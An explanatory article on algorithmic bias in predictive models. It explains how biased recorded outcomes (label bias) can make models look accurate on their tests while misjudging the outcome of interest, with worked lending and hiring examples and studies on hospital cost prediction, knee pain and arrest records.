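# Algorithmic bias in data and models, and why it makes predictions inaccurate

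## How models learn from records, and what "bias" and "accuracy" mean

Algorithmic bias is a pattern in the output of a computer system that disadvantages some groups of people, or misjudges them more than others. Much of the research on it concerns predictive models, which use records of earlier people to estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient has a disease. Lenders, hospitals, employers, courts and welfare agencies use them. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, applies the term to outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate". This definition includes both injustice and inaccuracy, but a model can have one without the other. Whether biased records make predictions inaccurate depends on what is wrong with the records and on what one checks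 the predictions against.

### Learning from past loans

Suppose a lender has files on 5,000 people whose loans have ended. Each file contains inputs (income, existing debts, years in the current job, missed payments) and a recorded outcome, also called the label, which is 1 if the lender recorded that the borrower repaid and 0 if it recorded a default. The lender wants a formula that takes a new applicant's inputs and returns a score, an estimate of the chance of repayment.

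A loan officer could write such a formula by hand, but in supervised learning a computer works it out from the files. The formula has adjustable weights, in the simplest case one for each input. For every past borrower, the computer calculates a score and compares it with the recorded outcome. A score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the borrower repaid and by 0.7 if the borrower defaulted. The oldest method, least squares, uses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. Larger models have far more weights and often measure error differently, but the procedure is much the same.

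If 100 borrowers have identical inputs, the formula has to give them all the same score. If 75 of them repaid, a score of 0.9 produces squared errors that add up to 21, while a score of 0.75 produces 18.75, the lowest possible total. Fitting therefore pulls each score towards the average recorded outcome among people with the same inputs. *Classification*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, states this result in general form. The calculation uses only the files, so a repaid loan that a clerk entered as a default counts exactly as much as a correct entry.

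A flexible enough formula can reproduce all 5,000 outcomes by fitting the quirks of particular borrowers, and still predict wrongly for new applicants. So the lender fits the weights on 4,000 files and tests the formula on the other 1,000.

Lenders have good reason to make this effort. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, cites a 2002 study in which automated mortgage underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate than human underwriting. In practice, the relevant comparison for a model is often a loan officer's judgment, which has its own biases.

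### What the test measures

To keep the arithmetic small, let the model give only three different scores. On the 1,000 held-back files the results are these:

| Score | Borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is true. Here it is 80%, since 800 of the 1,000 repaid. The lender needs a cut-off to turn scores into yes-or-no predictions. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best cut-off is 0.5, so the lender predicts repayment for everyone who scores 0.95 or 0.75.

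Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the outcome. The model is right about 720 people who repaid and 120 who defaulted, so its accuracy is 84%. That is only four percentage points better than predicting repayment for everybody, which would not help the lender identify who is likely to default.

The two error rates are more informative. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model marks as positive: of the 200 borrowers who defaulted, it predicted repayment for 80, or 40%. The false negative rate is the reverse mistake, and of the 800 who repaid, the model predicted default for 80, or 10%. A false positive costs the lender money. A false negative, once the lender acts on it, costs a reliable applicant a loan. (Many credit models treat default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the two names, and *Classification* warns that this is a frequent source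 of confusion.)

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University break the total error down into these two rates and the base rate. In the example:

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.16

which is the 16% of predictions that were wrong. The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. Apply a model with the same two error rates to a population in which only half the people repay, and the error rises to 25%. Accuracy depends on who is in the test set as well as on the model, so a difference in accuracy between two groups may come partly from their base rates.

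Calibration means that scores match actual outcomes. Of the 200 people who scored 0.75, 150 repaid, which is 75%, and the other two scores match their repayment rates equally well. The stricter requirement, and the one that matters for bias, is that people with the same score should have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Say that 120 of those 200 borrowers live in a city and 80 in the countryside. If 90 city borrowers and 60 rural ones repaid, the score is right for both groups. If 100 and 50 repaid, it is still right for the 200 overall, but too low for the city borrowers (83% repaid) and too high for the rural ones (63%).

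Ordinary training often produces scores that are close to calibrated for each group, even when that isn't an explicit goal. *Classification* reports that a standard model, trained on US census data to predict income, had scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibration can only be checked against recorded outcomes, which here were recorded incomes.

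The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The lender's 800 repayers and 200 defaulters form 160,000 pairs, and the AUC is 0.825. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. If the lender accepts only scores of 0.95, the false positive rate drops to 15%, the false negative rate rises to about 29% and accuracy falls to 74%, but the AUC is still 0.825.

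For decades, developers judged a model by a single measure of performance, calculated over a whole test set. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can do very well on average and still systematically reject creditworthy applicants from a minority group.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" causes confusion because different fields use it for different things. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) define it neutrally, as deviation from a standard, and argue that calling something biased means little unless one names the standard. Most of the confusion about bias in predictive models involves three standards.

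In statistics, the standard is the true value, so an estimator is biased if its average differs from the quantity it estimates. *Introduction* gives the hypothetical example of Amazon's delivery estimates consistently being a few hours too early. This systematic error would be annoying, but it wouldn't wrong any group if it affected all customers alike. Statisticians even introduce such errors on purpose, because a slightly biased estimator can vary much less from one small sample to the next and so, as Danks and London note, perform more reliably in future use.

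In public debate, calling a system biased is usually a moral claim that it treats a group unjustly. A system can do this without any statistical error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a bank with accurate data on income and wealth. The average Black American has less of both than the average white American, so a model that never sees an applicant's race may still give Black applicants lower scores on average. If earlier discrimination produced the gap in wealth, a bank that acts on the scores may compound the injustice. Philosophers disagree about how much weight this should carry against other considerations, and more careful record-keeping would not settle the disagreement.

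The remaining sense of bias applies to data, and the standard is whatever people take the data to measure. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from lending. Some measures of repayment history count only loans from formal banking institutions. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, relied more on informal lending, so these measures understate how reliably their members have repaid. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this measurement bias and separates it from historical bias, where a difference between groups exists in the world, such as the difference between men's and women's average incomes. With measurement bias, the difference may exist only in the data. The two can look the same in a finished dataset, which is a large part of why people argue about them.

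The term "bias" has no settled usage. Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" for both measurement error and unrepresentative samples, which can leave a group with too few examples in the training data (under-representation). They distinguish it from "societal bias", which would remain even if someone could measure crime perfectly. Injustice can also cause measurement bias, as when discriminatory policing distorts arrest records, so one dataset can be biased in more than one sense.

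In 1996, before the boom in machine learning, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified biases by their source, and their scheme is still used. They called a computer system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, which excludes random glitches and systematic errors that harm nobody unfairly. They distinguished pre-existing bias, which has roots in social institutions and attitudes; technical bias, which arises from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which appears once a system is in use. A lender's model could show all three. It might copy the prejudices of past loan officers, lose information because a form has no field for irregular income, or become less accurate years later when freelancers start applying for loans designed for salaried staff.

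### The recorded outcome and the target outcome

Errors in inputs do harm mainly when they vary from person to person or from group to group. If every file understated income by half, the fitting procedure would double the weight on income, and the predictions would come out the same. An error in the outcome carries into the predictions even when it is the same for everyone, because the formula is fitted to the outcome. *Introduction* states that bias in the definition of the outcome is "guaranteed to bias the predictions" relative to what the user meant to predict.

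The target outcome is what a model's user wants to predict, and the recorded outcome is what the data contain. A lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay a loan, but its files show what was entered in its books. In lending the two are usually close, but in other fields they can differ greatly. A hospital interested in the quality of its care may have data on readmissions, an example given in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). An employer looking for good workers has managers' reviews. A court concerned with future crime has arrests, and *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) observes that arrests relate to crime differently in minority communities that the police patrol more heavily. Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded and target outcomes that differs between groups. Sometimes the gap is negligible, as when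 a court directly records whether a defendant appeared on the day.

People sometimes supply the outcomes by judgment, for example by marking online comments as toxic or harmless. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each of these labels as a measurement that reflects both the property being judged and the annotator's habits of thought, situation and social setting.

Whoever chooses the recorded outcome considers more than how close it is to the target. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who wanted an outcome that was valid but also simple, cheap to obtain, usable elsewhere and predictable. When a candidate fell short on one of these, they sometimes swapped it for another. Choosing an outcome for its predictability can mislead, because switching to one that is easier to predict improves the test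 results whether or not it is closer to what the user wants to know.

The usual test does not detect this problem, because the held-back files contain the same kind of outcome as the files used for fitting. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that a model can pass such tests if it predicts the substitute accurately, even when it predicts the intended outcome badly. In one of Coston's cases, a British welfare agency wanted to detect fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the agency used inaccurate claims as a substitute, and these included honest mistakes. A model could be very good at finding inaccurate claims but not much good at finding fraud.

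Accuracy therefore comes in two kinds. Accuracy on the record is how well predictions match recorded outcomes in held-back data. Accuracy on the target, which often nobody has measured, is how well predictions match the target outcome. In the lender's 1,000 test files, 40 of the 200 people listed as defaulters might have repaid through a collection agency whose payments never reached the lender's books. Accuracy on the record would still be 84%. If the model predicted default for all 40, those predictions would match the records but be wrong, and its accuracy on the target would be 80%. If it predicted repayment for all 40, the test would count 40 correct predictions as errors, and its accuracy on the target would be 88%. The lender cannot tell from the test files which of these is true.

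Y is the recorded outcome, Y\* is the target outcome, and Ŷ is the model's prediction. Accuracy on the record is the probability that Ŷ = Y, and accuracy on the target is the probability that Ŷ = Y\*. How do biased records affect each probability?

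## When the recorded outcome is not the outcome of interest

The effect of errors in the records depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a health insurer uses a patient's medical bill for the coming year as a measure of how much care the patient needs. Equally ill patients have different bills, for reasons such as a cancelled appointment or a charge entered twice. If these differences have a standard deviation of $3,000 and are unrelated to anything in the patients' files, they largely cancel out when a model averages over similar patients. The average bill of 100 such patients is typically off by about $300, and that of 10,000 by about $30.

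Suppose one group of patients receives $1,800 less care a year than equally ill patients outside it. The group's average bill then understates its need for care by $1,800, whether the data cover 100 patients or 10,000. Adding records makes the estimate of the average bill more precise but does not reduce this error.

This second kind of error is label bias. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in medical scans used to train software to outline organs, the outlines are usually biased by being consistently too small or too large. In medical records, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points to underdiagnosis, where people with poor access to care can have an illness that is never recorded. Arrests are a similarly flawed record of crime.

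Errors affect yes-or-no outcomes a little differently, because a wrong entry can only turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. In the earlier example, the lender's model gave scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40. If clerks had recorded a random 10% of all outcomes the wrong way round, the fitted scores would be about 0.86, 0.70 and 0.42. More data would not restore the original scores, but they would stay in the same order and on the same sides of the 0.5 cut-off, so the lender would make the same decisions. If the clerks had instead entered 40% of rural borrowers' repayments as defaults and made no other mistakes, a model whose inputs showed who lived in the countryside would give a score of 0.45 to rural borrowers who should score 0.75. The lender would turn them away, although three-quarters of them would have repaid.

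### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of label bias comes from American hospitals. Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Unlike most outside researchers, they had access to the inputs, the predictions, the outcome the developer had chosen, and data on the patients' later health.

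The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year to produce a risk score. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

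The software's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, so that was the target outcome. The recorded outcome was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Obermeyer and colleagues checked calibration against both, by comparing Black and White patients who had the same scores:

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
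| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were nearly calibrated for cost. Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than White patients with similar scores. But the scores were not calibrated for illness. Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients there.

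A count of conditions is an imperfect measure of health, since a patient usually has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier research, the blood sugar difference alone implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

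The cause was a gap in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients' care. Comparing people with the same specific illnesses reduced the gap to $1,144. This gap isn't visible in the overall averages, where Black patients' care cost more than White patients' care ($8,442 against $7,540). But Black patients were considerably sicker, with 1.9 active conditions on average against 1.2, so the software could give them slightly higher scores on average and still underestimate how ill they were.

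Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, but they list likely reasons from earlier research. Even with insurance, poorer patients may struggle to arrange transport, time off work or child care. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and Black patients trust the health system less. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

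Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the problem, presumably because the previous year's bills already reflected the same gap. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have ranked many patients wrongly by need. Obermeyer and colleagues write that, in this setting, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

### Changing what the model predicts

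Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in the recorded outcome. One predicted total cost. Another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. All three excluded race. The researchers fitted them on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows how much of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for, by each model's scores:

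| The model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Switching from total cost to illness reduced the top group's share of all costs by about a quarter and raised its share of all illness by about two-fifths. The proportion of Black patients in the group nearly doubled. Someone who looked only at the cost results would conclude that the switch had made the model less accurate, and they would be right if the goal were to predict spending.

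The study's most prominent figure, 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. Under the original software's scores, 17.7% of patients above the 97th percentile were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but it involves no new model, and a hospital could not carry it out in advance because it uses illnesses recorded during the year covered by the software's predictions. The 26.7% figure comes from a model that predicted illness directly.

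The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

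A developer who has no better outcome to predict can sometimes reduce the damage by using fewer inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed this in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, using a synthetic version of the same hospital data. They trained two models to predict cost. The larger model used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the smaller used 128, all about current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients.

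Extra inputs usually improve predictions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that they help, or at least do no harm on average, when the gap between record and target is random noise unrelated to the inputs. With label bias, however, an extra input can improve predictions of the record and worsen predictions of the target. Under fairly general conditions, this happens when the input correlates positively with one and negatively with the other among people who are alike on the remaining inputs. A developer can calculate the correlation with the record, but estimating the correlation with the target usually requires an assumption about how the records came about, because nobody has measured the target.

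### Doctors' judgement, and the case for predicting cost

Optum, the UnitedHealth Group business behind the software, called the study's conclusions misleading. According to Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company said health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to choose patients. A statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database described "the doctor's expertise" as the most important of these.

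Human review corrected very little of the bias, judging by a rough test on the hospital's enrolment data. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made the share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. The patients who joined were also no sicker than randomly picked patients would have been. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, against 3.4% for the random pick and 6.4% for the selection by predicted health. These figures do not isolate doctors' judgement, because administrative rules also affected who could join.

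A better argument for the software is that cost was a sensible thing to predict. UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Government Technology, and the calibration figures support that. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable. Part of the programme's purpose was to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. If an insurer only wants to know next year's spending, the recorded outcome is the outcome of interest and there is no label bias. Whether the insurer should use that prediction to distribute nursing care is a moral question.

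But even a programme that exists to save money needs the patients whose bills it can reduce, who are not necessarily those with the highest bills. Care management mainly prevents crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. It can therefore save little on a patient whose treatment is expensive but unavoidable. Avoidable cost is closer to the programme's purpose than total cost. It was also the better choice on financial grounds, because the model that predicted it found more avoidable cost than the total-cost model did (21.5% against 18.7%). The group that model selected was 21% Black, compared with 14% for the total-cost model.

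Avoidable cost is still a substitute for the ideal target, which would be the difference that the programme makes to each patient. Nobody observes that difference directly, because no patient both joins the programme and stays out of it. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

### Learning from patients' pain

Finding a better outcome was fairly easy in the cost case because the hospital already had data on illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite other cases where predicting a different outcome reduced racial inequality, including a 2021 experiment on knee X-rays led by Emma Pierson and co-authored by Obermeyer. The outcome usually recorded for those X-rays was a doctor's grading of the image.

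Black Americans with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays look equally bad to doctors. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make their pain worse, or the standard grading scale might miss damage inside the knee. That scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, runs from 0 to 4, and doctors developed it decades ago in white British populations.

Pierson's team trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 patients. Its main task was to predict how much pain the patient reported in the X-rayed knee, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the image alone. During training it also learned to predict the doctors' gradings, which steered it towards medically meaningful features. The team then tested it on 1,295 other patients.

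In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' scores. Adjusting for the doctors' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's prediction reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the prediction explained 43%. The network also explained more of the gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30% against 8%). It predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups too, so it had not merely learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray.

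The choice of outcome was only part of the reason the network explained more of the racial gap than the grade did. When the team removed every Black patient from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The grade matters because patients with worse grades are more likely to get knee replacements. The team estimated that replacing the grade with the network's measure would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. The estimate came from a simulation, and the team could not observe how surgeons decide.

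The network still predicted individual patients' pain poorly, explaining 16% of the variation compared with 10% for the grade. The team could not identify which features of the knee it used. More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, and could come from outside the knee or from damage that X-rays don't show. Reported pain also has errors, since two people with the same damage may describe their pain differently. But for an operation done largely to relieve pain, the patient's report is closer to the outcome of interest than a grade of how the bones look.

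### What has changed by 2026

Some developers have changed what their tools predict. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from cardiology. An early calculator, the Framingham Risk Score, predicted only coronary heart disease. Doctors used it to judge overall cardiovascular risk, but it did not count heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure.

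Progress in moving away from predicting cost is less clear. Five years after the hospital study, Coots and colleagues still described predicting patients' future expenses as "a common strategy" for choosing who gets care management. ASTP, a technology office in the US health department, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, described by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 79% of those with predictive models used them to identify high-risk outpatients, broadly the job the cost-based software did.

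Only 44% of the hospitals with such models in the 2023 survey had checked them for bias on their own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals were also less likely to run local tests when they used the models for outpatient follow-up than for inpatients. ASTP reports that by 2024 most hospitals did some testing for bias, but fewer tested all or most of their models. A bias check can also miss bias if it uses the wrong outcome. For example, a check based on cost would have passed the software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined.

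When the outcome of interest cannot be recorded well, a developer can still look for signs that a model is tracking something it should not. Coston gives the example of St George's Medical School, which withdrew an admissions algorithm that had learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Coston proposes comparing how well a model predicts acceptable outcomes, such as later grades, with how well it predicts something it should not be tracking, such as race. On one set of admissions data, a model passed this test for gender but not for race. Failing gives the developer a reason to reconsider what the model is for, though it does not prove that the model is tracking race.

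Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in many health programmes, and a 2024 rule applies this ban to software that supports decisions about patient care. A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, explains that those parts concern the definition of sex discrimination. Under CustomsMobile's *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), health organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. This duty would probably apply to the cost-based software, which used age and sex. A tool that used only diagnoses and past bills could fall outside the duty, even if it predicted cost instead of illness and underestimated the same patients' needs.

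## Why a biased model can score well on its test

Test data held back from a dataset has the same distortions as the data used for training, so a model scores higher when it repeats a distortion it has learned. This can give the less accurate of two models the higher score.

### A test with wrong answers

Suppose an employer has files on 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 500 were qualified. All the qualified applicants passed a practical skills test and everyone else failed it, so this one input identifies them perfectly. The recorded outcome is a manager's verdict on whether the applicant was qualified. The managers wrongly recorded 60% of the qualified applicants in group B as unqualified and judged everyone else correctly.

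Of the 500 people in B who passed the skills test, the files therefore list 200 as qualified and 300 as unqualified. A model fitted to these files, with the test result and the group as inputs, gives each of the 500 a score of 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5 it rejects them, along with the 500 who failed, so it rejects all of B. The alternative is a simple rule that accepts everyone who passed:

| | Correct on the record | Accuracy on the record | Correct on the target | Accuracy on the target |
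|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 1,800 | 90% | 1,500 | 75% |
| Accept everyone who passed | 1,700 | 85% | 2,000 | 100% |

No rule based on these two inputs scores higher than the fitted model when tested against the record. An employer who chose by test results would therefore adopt the fitted model over the rule that makes no mistakes.

A calibration check would not detect the bias. The files record 40% of the people who scored 0.4 as qualified, which matches the score, but in fact all of them are qualified. Splitting the errors by group would raise some suspicion, because the model rejects all 200 people in B whom the managers considered qualified, but it would not show that the other 300 are qualified too.

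Studying the files more closely would not show whether the model's 90% is correct either. The same files could come from a firm where the managers were always right and the skills test worked less well for group B, so that only 200 of the 500 who passed could do the job. In that firm, the 90% would be correct.

Now suppose the managers misjudge 40% of B's qualified applicants instead of 60%. The files then list 300 of the 500 as qualified, and the score for all 500 rises to 0.6. The model accepts all 500, and every yes-or-no answer is right. Its accuracy on the record is still 90%, because the test counts its correct answers for the 200 misjudged people as errors. A model with 90% accuracy on the record can therefore have 75% or 100% accuracy on the target.

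The scores are still biased, though, because qualified people in A score 1.0 and equally qualified people in B score 0.6. If the employer fills 500 or fewer vacancies from the top of the list, every job goes to someone in A.

When error rates are calculated from the record, the model even appears to favour B, the group it underrates. It accepts 200 of the 700 people in B who are recorded as unqualified, a false positive rate of 29%, compared with zero in A.

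### How much error the distortion adds

To generalize, let m(X) be the average target outcome among people with inputs X, and let b(X) be the distortion, so that the average recorded outcome among the same people is m(X) + b(X). In the first version of the example, b(X) is −0.6 for the qualified applicants in B and zero for everyone else. Fitting pulls each score towards the average recorded outcome, so a perfectly fitted model gives a score of m(X) + b(X).

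For one person, the model's error on the target is Y\* − m(X) − b(X). Squaring this and averaging over everybody gives three terms:

average of (Y\* − m(X))² − 2 × average of (Y\* − m(X))b(X) + average of b(X)²

The first term is the smallest squared error that any formula can reach with these inputs, since people with identical inputs can still have different outcomes. The middle term is zero, because people with the same inputs share the same b(X) and their differences from m(X) cancel out. That leaves:

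squared error on the target = minimum + average of b(X)²

In the example, the minimum is zero because the skills test is perfect. A quarter of the applicants have a distortion of −0.6, so the squared error is 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. When the managers misjudge 40%, the squared error is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04.

Training on more files of the same kind does not reduce the added error, because it brings the score of B's qualified applicants closer to 0.4 rather than 1. A bigger test set only measures more precisely how well the model predicts the record.

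Conversely, the ideal model must score worse on a biased test. If a model gave everyone the ideal score, m(X), its squared error on the record would exceed the minimum by the same average of b(X)². In the example, its squared error would be 0.15, against 0.06 for the fitted model.

### When an extra input does harm

The fitted model could single out group B only because the group was one of its inputs. Without that input, it would give all 1,000 people who passed the skills test a score of 0.7, and accept them. Adding the group improves the squared error on the record and doubles it on the target:

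| Inputs | Squared error on the record | Squared error on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Skills test | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Skills test and group | 0.060 | 0.090 |

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a theorem that says exactly when this happens. Let G be the amount by which the extra input reduces a perfectly fitted model's squared error on the record. G is never negative. Let C be the average covariance between the larger model's score and the target outcome, among people who are alike on the other inputs. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.) Then adding the input changes the squared error on the target by:

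G − 2C

So the input helps only if C is more than half of G. In the example, the group has no connection with being qualified once the employer knows the skills test result, so C is zero. The loss on the target therefore equals the gain on the record, 0.045. If C were negative, the loss would be larger than the gain. This happens when an input with a fixed weight has opposite correlations with the record and the target.

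Removing the group works here because A's correct records pull up the average, but it does not always work. If B made up 82% of the applicants and the managers misjudged 70% of its qualified members, a model without the group would give everyone who passed the skills test a score of about 0.43. It would then reject the qualified people in A as well as those in B.

### Arrest as a record of crime

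In the United States, judges often use an estimate of risk to decide whether to hold someone after an arrest, and the estimate commonly comes from a statistical tool. The tool learns from records of arrests or convictions, which leave out crimes that nobody reports to the police.

Arrests also depend on where the police are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. In another study they cite, researchers estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after they adjusted for how much people sped.

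To see how this affects predictions, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a simple mathematical model with two periods. In each period, a person's arrests depend on their behaviour and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. Behaviour in the first period affects behaviour in the second. The neighbourhood may also affect behaviour, and a number called β sets how strongly. The researchers compared two predictions of second-period arrests, one based on past arrests alone and the other on past arrests and neighbourhood.

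Adding the neighbourhood improved predictions of arrests but, when β was small, made predictions of behaviour worse. Two people might each have three past arrests, one living in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed area. It takes fewer offences to be arrested three times where there are more police, so the person from the heavily policed area has probably offended less and will probably offend less in future. But the police are also more likely to catch that person again, so a model trained on arrests raises the score for that address, when the address should lower the predicted risk of crime. If neighbourhoods strongly affect behaviour, the address becomes useful for predicting it.

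The researchers next used 25,918 real felony cases from arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their smaller model predicted rearrest from a person's age and number of past arrests. The larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated offending with a formula in which it fell with age and rose with past arrests. Another number in the formula, ρ, set whether people arrested in heavily policed districts offended more or less than similar people arrested elsewhere.

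They tried values of ρ from −2 to 2 and measured each model's AUC for simulated offending. The smaller model did better when ρ was negative, and the larger one when ρ was positive enough. Because the offending was simulated, the experiment cannot show which model predicts real crime better. That depends on the true value of ρ, which a developer cannot work out from arrests. If police go where offending is higher, ρ could well be positive.

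The hospital data include later illness, which allowed a more direct check. In those data, the smaller of the two cost models found more of the patients with high needs. It left out past spending and demographics, which play the same role as neighbourhood does in the arrest model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution with inputs that have no obvious direct bearing on the risk. Such inputs often add little to predictions of the target and can make them worse.

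### Data with both outcomes

Few datasets contain both a biased outcome and the true one. Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders made one from existing files on secondary-school students, in which the true outcome is whether a student passed an exam. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), they argue that exam results are a fairer record than hiring decisions, because every student had a chance to show what they could do, while rejected job applicants do not.

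For the biased outcome, the researchers asked each volunteer to read short profiles of eight students, with details such as study time and alcohol consumption, then rank the students and guess their grades. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school, such as two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one. In one version of the data, the researchers recorded the bottom two students in each ranking as failing and the top two as passing, and left the other results unchanged.

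Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, compares this version with the exam results:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 | 346 |
| Of these, recorded as failing | 54 (15%) | 105 (30%) |
| Failed the exam | 67 | 82 |
| Of these, recorded as passing | 17 (25%) | 7 (9%) |

Some of this arose because volunteers often underrated students who drank heavily, most of whom were boys, not because they judged boys more harshly than girls with the same profile. Among the heavy drinkers, the share who passed but were marked as failing was slightly higher for girls (37%) than for boys (34%).

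In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the school data to compare methods for making predictions fairer. They trained models on the volunteers' biased predictions, then tested them on both those predictions and the exam results. Methods that balanced accuracy and fairness better on the biased predictions did worse on the exam results. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a method that models the bias explicitly predicted the exam results better than the alternatives, but the alternatives appeared better when tested on the biased predictions. These comparisons use data on only 856 students, of whom 149 failed, and the researchers provoked some of the bias on purpose.

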